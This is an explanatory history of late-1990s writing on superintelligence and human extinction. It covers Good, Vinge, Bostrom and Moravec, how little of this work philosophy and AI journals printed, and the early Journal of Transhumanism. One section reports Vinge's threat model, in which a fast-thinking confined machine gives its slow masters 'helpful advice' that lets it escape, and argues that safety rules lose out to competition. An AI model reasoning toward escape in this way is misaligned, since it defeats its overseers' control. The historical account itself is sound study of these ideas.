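# Academic neglect of superintelligence in the late 1990s and the outlets that published the work instead

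## What was being claimed about superintelligence and human extinction in the late 1990s?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In the late 1990s, a few philosophers, roboticists, economists and self-taught writers argued that computers might reach that level within decades, and that humanity might not survive its technology. Journals of philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) published little of this work. Most of it circulated through the *Journal of Transhumanism* (a small electronic journal founded in 1998), obscure periodicals about the future, mailing lists and personal websites.

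These writers used *intelligence explosion* to mean a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of machines designs a better one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term *singularity* for the upheaval he expected once machines surpass humans. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found uses of the word ranging from any technological change too fast to predict up to literally infinite speed and intelligence.

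An *existential risk* is a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term only in the early 2000s, so writers in the 1990s mostly spoke of extinction. *Transhumanism* is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote this view. The association was the first publisher of the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

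### Good's argument of 1965

The central argument was by then more than thirty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
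3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same in their turn.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", with human intelligence left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

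The argument depends on someone building a first machine, and Good responded to doubts that anyone would pay for one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since human brains are cheaper to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be a poor investment, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the money.

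In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build up to an ultraintelligent machine in stages. They would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at greater expense build one with that of a human baby, and for a little more, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was more cautious, and claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

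Chalmers later restated the reasoning as three premises: machines will reach human level, they will soon pass the most intelligent human, and soon after that they will be as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. He made each premise conditional on nothing intervening, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Good's point about machines designing machines mainly supports the third premise. Most of the forecasting in the 1990s addressed the separate question of whether anyone would build the first machine.

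Good touched on the danger but did not develop it. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he estimated what such a machine would be worth. An economist had valued J. M. Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain". It might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the race redundant. Most of the paper's 58 pages are about a different subject, a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. Vinge included the condition about docility when he quoted the famous passage, but Chalmers ended his quotation just before it.

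Good presented the material at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers the following January. He then published it in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a respectable book series from Academic Press.

### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vinge, who taught in the Department of Mathematical Sciences at San Diego State University, first wrote about the singularity in a January 1983 opinion piece for the popular science magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. NASA printed it in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). According to NASA, the organisers wanted to encourage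 thinking across disciplines about the technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years, so the setting suited long-range speculation. Vinge also published a slightly changed version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* and let anyone copy the full text unaltered.

Vinge began by predicting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

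Vinge then argued that progress would speed up once something more intelligent than a human was driving it, and that this progress would include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He compared this with the arrival of human beings. Natural selection tests solutions slowly, in the world itself, while people can test them in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do the same much faster again would open a comparable gap between themselves and people.

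Vinge thought that Good had caught the essence of this but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not think governments could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country forbidding the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

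Vinge doubted that people could control such a machine through physical confinement or built-in rules, the methods proposed by Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about molecular-scale manufacturing. He asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also made escape possible. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

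If neither prevention nor confinement works, he said, the outcome could be "pretty bad", possibly including the physical extinction of the human race. He found it more frightening that minds roughly equal to ours might survive as components inside larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing.

He acknowledged that this might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, and progress in chips might level off before closing the gap. He also hoped that people could influence the starting conditions. He recommended work on close partnerships between humans and computers as an alternative to building independent machines, though he admitted he could not show that this was safer.

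### The people of the late 1990s

The few people who took up these ideas had varied professional backgrounds. Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, where he received his degree in 2000. The Oxford affiliation on the web copy of his 1998 paper on superintelligence was added later. Robin Hanson, who had studied social science at the California Institute of Technology, was a health-policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager in the United States with no degree, who published his essays on his own website.

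Two of the participants had much more standing. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Harvard University Press had published his book *Mind Children* in 1988. He had also given a keynote alongside Vinge in Ohio. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, had long worked on the philosophy of cosmology and published a book on human extinction in 1996. He was not part of the transhumanist circle.

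Several of the younger writers knew one another's work, often from the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists. Bostrom thanked Hanson and Sandberg for comments on his superintelligence paper.

### Dates, speed and danger

Bostrom (1998) gave the fullest statement of the forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He first estimated how much computing the brain does. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, and signals cross each synapse about 10² times a second and carry perhaps 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this as close to an upper limit because the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly. His lower figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second, came from Moravec, who had compared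 the human retina with robots' edge-detection programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so the lower figure was about six doublings away and the upper one about sixteen. Assuming that speed doubles every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines that fast. He thought programmers could develop the software by imitating how the brain learns, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand enough about this in about fifteen years.

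He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Machines would help to design better machines, faster chips would speed up even an unimproved program, and one machine could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. Yudkowsky had given a starker version of the argument in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that machines as capable as humans take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they take no more than four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the process somewhere, and Yudkowsky later withdrew both the argument from hardware trends and the date he had drawn from it, 2021.

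It is harder to judge how confident these people were. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had meant to present one side of the question, and that he thought the probability of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50%.

The claims about extinction were briefer and less definite. Near the end of his 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that people might come to see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy, and even the survival, of the human species. He regarded it as an open dispute whether programmers could give such machines motives that would guarantee our safety. If they could not, he thought somebody would probably build the machines anyway, out of curiosity, ideology or desire for profit. AI was not always the main worry. *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998), an introductory article, listed the extinction of intelligent life among the possible results of new technology,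 but its example was terrorists using nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. The entry on superintelligent machines in the same list mentions no danger.

That article is mostly cheerful. Besides extinction, Bostrom discussed the possibility of lifelong emotional well-being, vastly longer lives and the settlement of other galaxies, and he offered transhumanism as a positive alternative to banning whatever is new. Many of the others were also mainly hopeful. Moravec thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children, as the title of his book suggests, and did not think it would be a tragedy if they replaced us. In 2001 Bostrom added a note to the article saying that he now gave more attention to obstacles and downsides.

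### Routes into print

Academic writers normally establish claims like these through peer review. An author submits a paper to a journal, and the editor asks experts in the subject whether the argument is sound and new enough to print. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Scholars use the result to help decide what to read, and universities use it when deciding whom to hire.

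A *preprint* is a paper that its author makes public before peer review, or without it. Physicists were already exchanging preprints electronically in the 1990s, and anyone with a personal website could post their own.

A *semi-academic outlet* falls between an established journal and a personal website. It follows some scholarly customs, such as references or reviewers, but lacks the standing of an established journal or press. The *Journal of Transhumanism* was one. The category is not sharply defined, and a single paper could appear in more than one kind of outlet. Bostrom's paper on superintelligence first appeared in the little-known *International Journal of Futures Studies*, and then stayed on his website, where he kept adding postscripts for ten years. *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, a philosophy journal, reprinted it in 2006.

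## How little did philosophy and AI journals publish on these questions?

Bostrom complained of academic neglect in two papers, and other writers took up a figure from the later one, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published in the journal *Global Policy*. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a large commercial database of academic publications, for the phrases "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction", and he presented the results in the paper as a bar chart. The chart has no exact numbers, but the bar for dung beetles is at about 900 papers and the bar for human extinction is at fewer than 50, a ratio of at least eighteen to one. Bostrom found it "striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with less important topics.

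Bostrom had said much the same a decade earlier, without a count. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he called it surprising how little systematic work existed on the subject. He wrote that there was more scholarly work "on the life-habits of the dung fly" than on existential risks, but gave no source. Biologists have studied the yellow dung fly closely, as a model of how males compete for mates. He admitted that researchers always conclude that their own field needs more research, but insisted that this time it was true. By 2013 he was director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that worked on these risks. He had good reason to pick a vivid comparison, so searches using terms chosen by other people would be a useful check on the numbers.

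### Counting again with other terms

After the news site Vox quoted Sandberg repeating the beetle comparison, a sceptical reader checked it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's money and career. The post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), used Google Scholar instead of Scopus and counted only results from 2018 onwards. The writer ran the searches on 4 February 2019, widening the terms for human extinction step by step.

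| Terms for human extinction | Results | Dung beetle results | Beetle results for each extinction result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human extinction" alone | 449 | 1,830 | 4.1 |
| Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1,830 | 1.9 |
| Adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts as well | 1,180 | 1,830 | 1.6 |
| The same terms, leaving out "citations" | about 1,180 | 1,080 | 0.9 |

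Including two technical terms for the same subject doubled the total. The last row depends on whether Google Scholar is set to include "citations", which are entries it has found only in the reference lists of other works. Excluding them removed 750 of the beetle results but hardly any of the others, which put human extinction slightly ahead.

The writer rejected that result because, in a sample from both searches, the beetle papers were all about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with existential risk. Two further searches had a similar problem. Shortening "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk" nearly matched the beetle count, but insurers use the shorter phrase for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as the beetle search, but nearly all of them were about natural history. The writer concluded that there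 were still more papers on the beetles than on existential risk.

Papers on beetles probably outnumber papers on the subject, but the margin is very uncertain. On a single day, the same database gave ratios from about four to one down to slightly less than one to one. All are far below Bostrom's eighteen to one, although growing interest in the subject between 2012 and 2018 may explain part of the difference.

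*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, is more hostile to Bostrom. It reports a March 2020 search of Scopus that found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 2,103 on "dung beetles", or about twenty-one to one, so his comparison had held up well. But the same database listed 7,166 papers on "genocide" and 138,280 on "extinction". The chapter acknowledges that the last number is inflated because psychologists use the word for the fading of a learned response. In JSTOR, a database mainly of the humanities and social sciences, "human extinction" produced 66,809 results. The chapter concludes that plenty of relevant research exists and that Bostrom missed it by keeping to his own narrow terms.

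The JSTOR figure is hard to believe as a count of work on human extinction, since it is 50% larger than the figure for genocide. JSTOR searches the full text of articles, so it may have matched any article that contained both "human" and "extinction". The more serious point is about genocide, which by Bostrom's definition is not an existential risk, however terrible, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy* rejects that definition, arguing that people who commit genocide are trying to permanently change which ways of being human exist. Anyone who agrees will think the field much larger, and much less neglected, than Bostrom did.

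### What the counts leave out

A keyword search misses a paper on famine after a nuclear war if the paper never uses the phrase "human extinction", and it counts a passing mention the same as a whole paper on the subject. A database made up mostly of journal articles will also undercount a subject that people mainly write books about. Counting papers also misses other kinds of work. According to the Forum post, governments and others outside science probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles.

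Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, took more care over the first of these problems. In July 2024 they collected all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" (roughly, the risk of a disaster that kills a significant fraction of humanity). They grouped the documents by how many references they shared, then read the titles and abstracts. They discarded eight groups as irrelevant, some because they used the phrase in another sense, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. They also warned that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses either term.

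Their growth figures still give Bostrom some support. About ten documents used either term in 2010, compared with more than 150 in 2023. So in 2010, eight years after he introduced the idea of existential risk, very few academics were writing about such risks under that name.

These counts are weak evidence about the 1990s. Bostrom's figure covers everything that Scopus listed by August 2012, including a decade of papers written after his own, and his chart does not divide the total by year. The totals for human extinction and dung beetles must both have been smaller in 1998, but the ratio between them could have been higher or lower. "Existential risk" dates from 2002 and "global catastrophic risk" came into use in 2008, so a search for either term among papers of the 1990s would find almost nothing, even if the journals had often covered the subject under other names.

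More fundamentally, none of these searches included "superintelligence", "ultraintelligent machine" or any similar phrase. They measured attention to human extinction or to global catastrophes in general, which many people had studied for reasons unrelated to intelligent machines.

### Extinction risks that scientists did study

Nuclear war is the clearest case. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) describe how scientists came to fear the climatic effects of a nuclear war as much as the radiation. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, and crops would fail around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco called this *nuclear winter*. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of it in *Science*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals, and Sagan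 discussed the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs*. In 1983 he told readers of *Parade* magazine that human extinction was a real possibility. He also calculated that some 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity survived for another ten million years. Bostrom later made a very similar argument about the value of the future.

Researchers had also published on asteroid impacts, although that literature was fairly new. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. Most geologists then doubted that global catastrophes happened, and many thought that mass extinctions were an illusion caused by gaps in the fossil record. According to Beard and Torres, the matter remained unsettled until researchers identified the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number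 of academic articles* on existential risk ranks two impact scientists, David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center and R. Grieve of the University of Western Ontario, at numbers 22 and 23.

Philosophers had also considered extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, which Oxford's Clarendon Press published in 1984, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between the first two. He argued that the difference between the last two is very much greater, because only the third outcome destroys the rest of human history. The book became central to moral philosophy, and Robert Adams discussed it at length in the *Philosophical Review* in 1989. The philosopher John Somerville had founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide in 1983 to try to apply philosophy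 to preventing human extinction.

Bostrom knew about much of this work. In 2002 he referred to a "vast literature" on the politics and strategy of nuclear war, and declined to add to it. In a note to the 2013 paper, he wrote that academics had done a great deal of work on particular risks but had rarely studied existential risk as such, or even human extinction in general. He gave four examples of this broader work, and only one, a book by Leslie, came out before 2000. He was complaining that hardly anyone compared the risks with one another or asked what they had in common, which is a more modest and defensible claim than the beetle chart suggests.

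### Thinking machines in the philosophy journals

Philosophers wrote a good deal about artificial intelligence between 1960 and 2000, but mostly about whether a machine could have a mind. Chalmers lists the main arguments. In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems of logic cannot prove, to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could ever reproduce human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a machine that imitated the brain perfectly might have no mind. Several of these arguments appeared in leading journals, including Lucas's in *Philosophy* and Block's in the *Philosophical Review*.

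These debates bear on superintelligence but leave most of the question open. Even if Lucas, Dreyfus or Penrose was right about the limits of computers, engineers might still build another kind of machine that works as the brain does. Searle and Block wrote about consciousness and understanding, but as Chalmers observes, a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Philosophers could therefore argue about machine minds for forty years without asking what would happen if machines became far more capable than people.

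Chalmers wrote in 2010 that one might expect the singularity to interest academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers greatly, but that in practice it had not. Good was an eminent academic, but few people had appreciated his 1965 article when it came out. Later discussion had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found.

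This is only Chalmers's impression, and he was hardly neutral. He wrote the paper after speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and one of his stated aims was to bring these ideas to the attention of philosophers and scientists. But he was also a leading philosopher of mind who had been interested in the ideas since he was a student, so he would probably have known if philosophers had been discussing them in the usual journals.

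The exceptions he knew of were works by Moravec (1988 and 1998), Bostrom (1998 and 2003), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005) and Hanson (2008). He also listed two symposia on superintelligent machines that Hofstadter organised, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Only three of the publications date from before 2000, and none of them is an article in an established philosophy or AI journal.

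### Exceptions before 2000

The list's most obvious omission is *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985), which Chalmers himself discusses on the previous page. Ray Solomonoff was a founder of AI research and had attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. He set out six future milestones, beginning with a general theory of problem solving and ending with machines far more capable than any single human. He estimated that the general theory would take between one and fifty years, and a machine that could improve itself another five to ten. Chalmers credits him with arguing, more than ten years before Yudkowsky did so on his website, that faster machines would design still faster ones.

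Solomonoff's paper took up five pages of *Human Systems Management*, a peer-reviewed journal that few philosophers or AI researchers would have had reason to read. In the abstract, Solomonoff promises suggestions for making good use of very rapid technological growth and does not mention any danger.

Moravec reached more people with two books predicting that machines would overtake humans. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, and Oxford University Press published its successor, *Robot*, a decade later. Both presses were well respected in universities. Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an even larger audience for "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", which *Scientific American* printed in October 1994. He answered yes, but added that the robots would be our children. Both men were writing mainly for general readers,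 and they didn't have to answer other specialists as they would have in a journal article.

AI researchers did publish some technical work on preventing machines from doing harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, presented theirs at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, one of the most selective in the field. They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The paper is about *softbots*, programs that carry out tasks for a user on a computer network, and it raises four questions:

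- How can a programmer give a formal definition of "harm", which is a rich but informal idea?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation?
- What should it do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm?
- When should it stop a person from harming herself?

People working on AI safety still ask versions of all four. But Weld and Etzioni, both at the University of Washington, had much less powerful machines in mind. They warned that society "will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers could make them credibly safe. Their concern was public acceptance of the technology, not human survival. A direct reply came seven years later, when Pynadath and Tambe (2001) presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* at a workshop on software agents in Seattle. They described the paper as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

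Work on Asimov's laws also appeared in *Computer*, a magazine of the professional engineering body IEEE. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) examined what the laws implied for information technology, in two parts totaling nineteen pages. Engineers were evidently willing to read about controlling intelligent machines, at least when the author started from a familiar story and ended with the systems they were building.

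On extinction, the main exception is Leslie's *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, which Routledge published in 1996. Leslie surveyed how humanity might die out and discussed whether its survival matters. He also defended the *doomsday argument*, which he and the physicist Brandon Carter had developed. If humanity were going to last for a very long time, almost everyone would be born after us, and it would be surprising to find ourselves so early among all the humans who will ever live. According to Leslie, this should make us expect extinction sooner than we otherwise would. Bostrom called the book excellent and drew on it for his own list of risks. Beard and Torres name Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees as the field's most notable forerunners, but Rees's book came out only in 2003. In the 1990s, Leslie was nearly alone among academic philosophers in treating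 human extinction as a subject in its own right.

The standard AI textbook of the period gives a rough idea of what researchers expected their students to know. The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995, has a short section in its final chapter headed "What if we do succeed?". The second edition, published in 2003, has a longer section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. It lists the end of the human race among the possible results of success, and discusses Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's singularity. The change suggests that the subject was becoming easier for mainstream researchers to mention, though a few textbook pages don't show that they were publishing research on it.

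### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Academics did not ignore superintelligence altogether. Good published in a respectable book series, Vinge spoke at a NASA symposium, and two of the best university presses published Moravec. Academics also did not neglect human extinction in general, since *Science* published work on nuclear winter and most moral philosophers encountered Parfit's argument.

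Journals of philosophy and AI seem to have printed very little before 2000 on whether machines would greatly surpass human intelligence, and even less on whether people would survive it. The best evidence is indirect. Chalmers and Bostrom both had reason to find earlier work, if only to cite it, and between them they found a handful of books and scattered papers, almost none of them in those journals. They could have missed some, as Chalmers's omission of Solomonoff shows, especially articles that used none of the later vocabulary. Only an issue-by-issue search of the journals of the 1980s and 1990s could measure the neglect. The beetle counts are no substitute for that search, and they don't show whether editors rejected such papers or hardly ever received any.

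## What was the Journal of Transhumanism, and how did it choose its papers?

The *Journal of Transhumanism* began as part of a campaign for academic recognition. On 2 February 1998, *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) told transhumanists on an email list that a World Transhumanist Association would soon be formed, with the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association would publish the journal, organise conferences and promote informed media coverage. It would therefore both promote transhumanism and judge research about it, although Bostrom promised reasoned debate and attention to the risks of new technology.

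The association barely existed yet. Bostrom called his message unofficial, offered free membership, and asked for volunteers to design a logo and run parts of the website. The journal was further along, since its first paper had arrived in December 1997. On 23 March, Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, told the list that the first issue was out and invited readers to forward the news to other lists and newsgroups. Its only paper was by Moravec, who was much better known than anyone running the journal.

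### Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job.

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each made up of a million points, and detects edges or movement at every point.
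2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. Matching the whole brain should therefore take 1,000 × 100,000, or 100 million MIPS.

This equals 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which Bostrom used as his lower estimate. The answer depends heavily on the third step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later account of his forecasts, Moravec recalled that he had once scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got a tenth as much.

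Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess, which would be consistent with the estimate. But he had no independent way to measure the fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

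The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already reach a few million MIPS. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when so many people were available. He therefore asked when enough computing power would cost about $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the war and every eighteen months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doubling every year by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

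Moravec also had to explain why AI had made so little progress when computers had improved so fast. He argued that AI researchers had not benefited from the faster machines. Their budgets shrank relative to the number of research groups, so a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990, as it had in 1960. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

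Moravec's paper stops at human-level intelligence. He compared the growth of computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social skills on the peaks. He suggested that people build arks, but did not discuss whether they might fail to survive the rise of machines.

### Comments on the first paper

The journal also published readers' comments on Moravec's paper with his replies, which are unusually good evidence of how people received it. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI. But he complained that it "does not attempt to be scholarly", because Moravec had not anticipated objections, and that it read like a chapter from a popular book. Moravec agreed that it was one. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book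 *Robot*, gives the same figures for the retina and the brain as the paper does.

Hanson supplied two of the missing objections. He argued that if progress depends on each researcher's computing power, funders should dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. He also pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from areas like chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought they would need fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster computers might not help solve.

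Moravec answered the first objection with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If funders kept only ten researchers and spent the savings on supercomputers, the ten would have enough in year 14 but could not do all the necessary trial and error. To the second objection, he replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious. He conceded that a sudden abundance of computing power would expose other bottlenecks, but insisted that computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

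Sandberg's comments look most like a referee's report. He dated them 10 March, thirteen days before Bostrom announced the issue, and Moravec called him "the reviewer" in his reply. Sandberg asked for more references and doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He also corrected a point about learning, saying that it removes connections between neurons but not the neurons themselves.

He had a more serious objection to scaling up by volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so he concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small. But a smaller multiple gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate too large. Sandberg's other method, which counted signals between small groups of neurons, did give a higher figure of 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can produce two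 small neurons as easily as one large one, but did not mention the error.

Moravec seems to have changed little in response. The published paper still describes learning as trimming away neurons, and it lists only two references, one to his own forthcoming book. He may have added the passage on quantum computers that use nuclear magnetic resonance, since Sandberg had noted that the work wasn't mentioned. The paper evidently had at least one careful and critical reader before publication, but Moravec did not have to satisfy him.

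Other readers continued the discussion after the issue came out. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, argued that speed was only one necessary condition, and that nobody yet knew how to represent complex knowledge or simulate the brain well. David Villa wrote that if twenty million dollars bought a machine close to human intelligence, thirty or forty million might buy one beyond it, a possibility Moravec had left out. That machine, Villa added, could then lead to "very cheap, very powerful super-minds". Moravec replied about funding but did not address super-minds. In the last comment, from March 1999, a reader asked for advice on achieving virtual immortality.

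### Reviewers and rejections

By October 1998, Hanson had taken over as chief editor. In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, Hanson (1998) told a mailing list that the journal had published two articles and that he hoped it would be known for academic quality. He said the journal used peer review but badly needed more reviewers because its subject crossed so many disciplines. Volunteers could send him a paragraph describing their expertise and the evidence for it, such as degrees, publications or projects.

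Reviewers did not need a university post or even a degree if Hanson found their other qualifications convincing. This was a sensible way to find people who understood, say, both neuroscience and computing, though it drew them from readers already interested in transhumanism. Such readers could spot technical errors, as Sandberg did, but were less likely to challenge assumptions they shared with the author.

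Reviewers worked quickly. Hanson reported that the slowest assessment so far had taken three weeks, and his own paper arrived on 10 April and came out in June. This pace did not last as the journal grew. In *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which now publishes the journal, then-editor Russell Blackford admitted that the journal had trouble getting referees' reports and had a backlog left over from a change of editors. He wrote that it rejected most submissions because they were not good enough, and that authors did not have to be academics.

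According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, the acceptance rate has historically been roughly 20%. If that rate held from the beginning, the twelve papers published from 1998 to 2002 were chosen from about sixty submissions. But the figure covers the journal's whole life and the source gives no yearly totals, so the early rate could have been quite different. A low acceptance rate is also poor evidence of quality when anyone can submit, because many of the rejected papers may have been hopeless.

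Neither Hanson's appeal nor the journal's history gives the number of referees for each paper or indicates whether they knew who the author was. There is also no account of who decided on submissions from editors or former editors.

Hanson, the journal's second editor, listed his 1998 article on his website under *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, together with pieces for *Wired* and the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*. He evidently did not count a paper in the journal as an academic publication.

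### The first twelve volumes

Each of the journal's first twelve volumes contained a single paper, according to its contents list, *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2003). A volume of an academic journal usually collects a year's issues, with many papers in each.

| Volume | Date | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 1998 | Hans Moravec | When computers will match the human brain |
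| 2 | June 1998 | Robin Hanson | What explosive economic growth would require |
| 3 | December 1998 | Scot Badger | A survey of attitudes to cryonics |
| 4 | November 1999 | John Hickman | The political economy of very large space projects |
| 5 | December 1999 | Anders Sandberg | The physics of "Jupiter brains", computers as big as planets |
| 6 | July 2001 | James Hughes | Cryonics and the future of death |
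| 7 | September 2001 | Robin Hanson | How to live if the world is a computer simulation |
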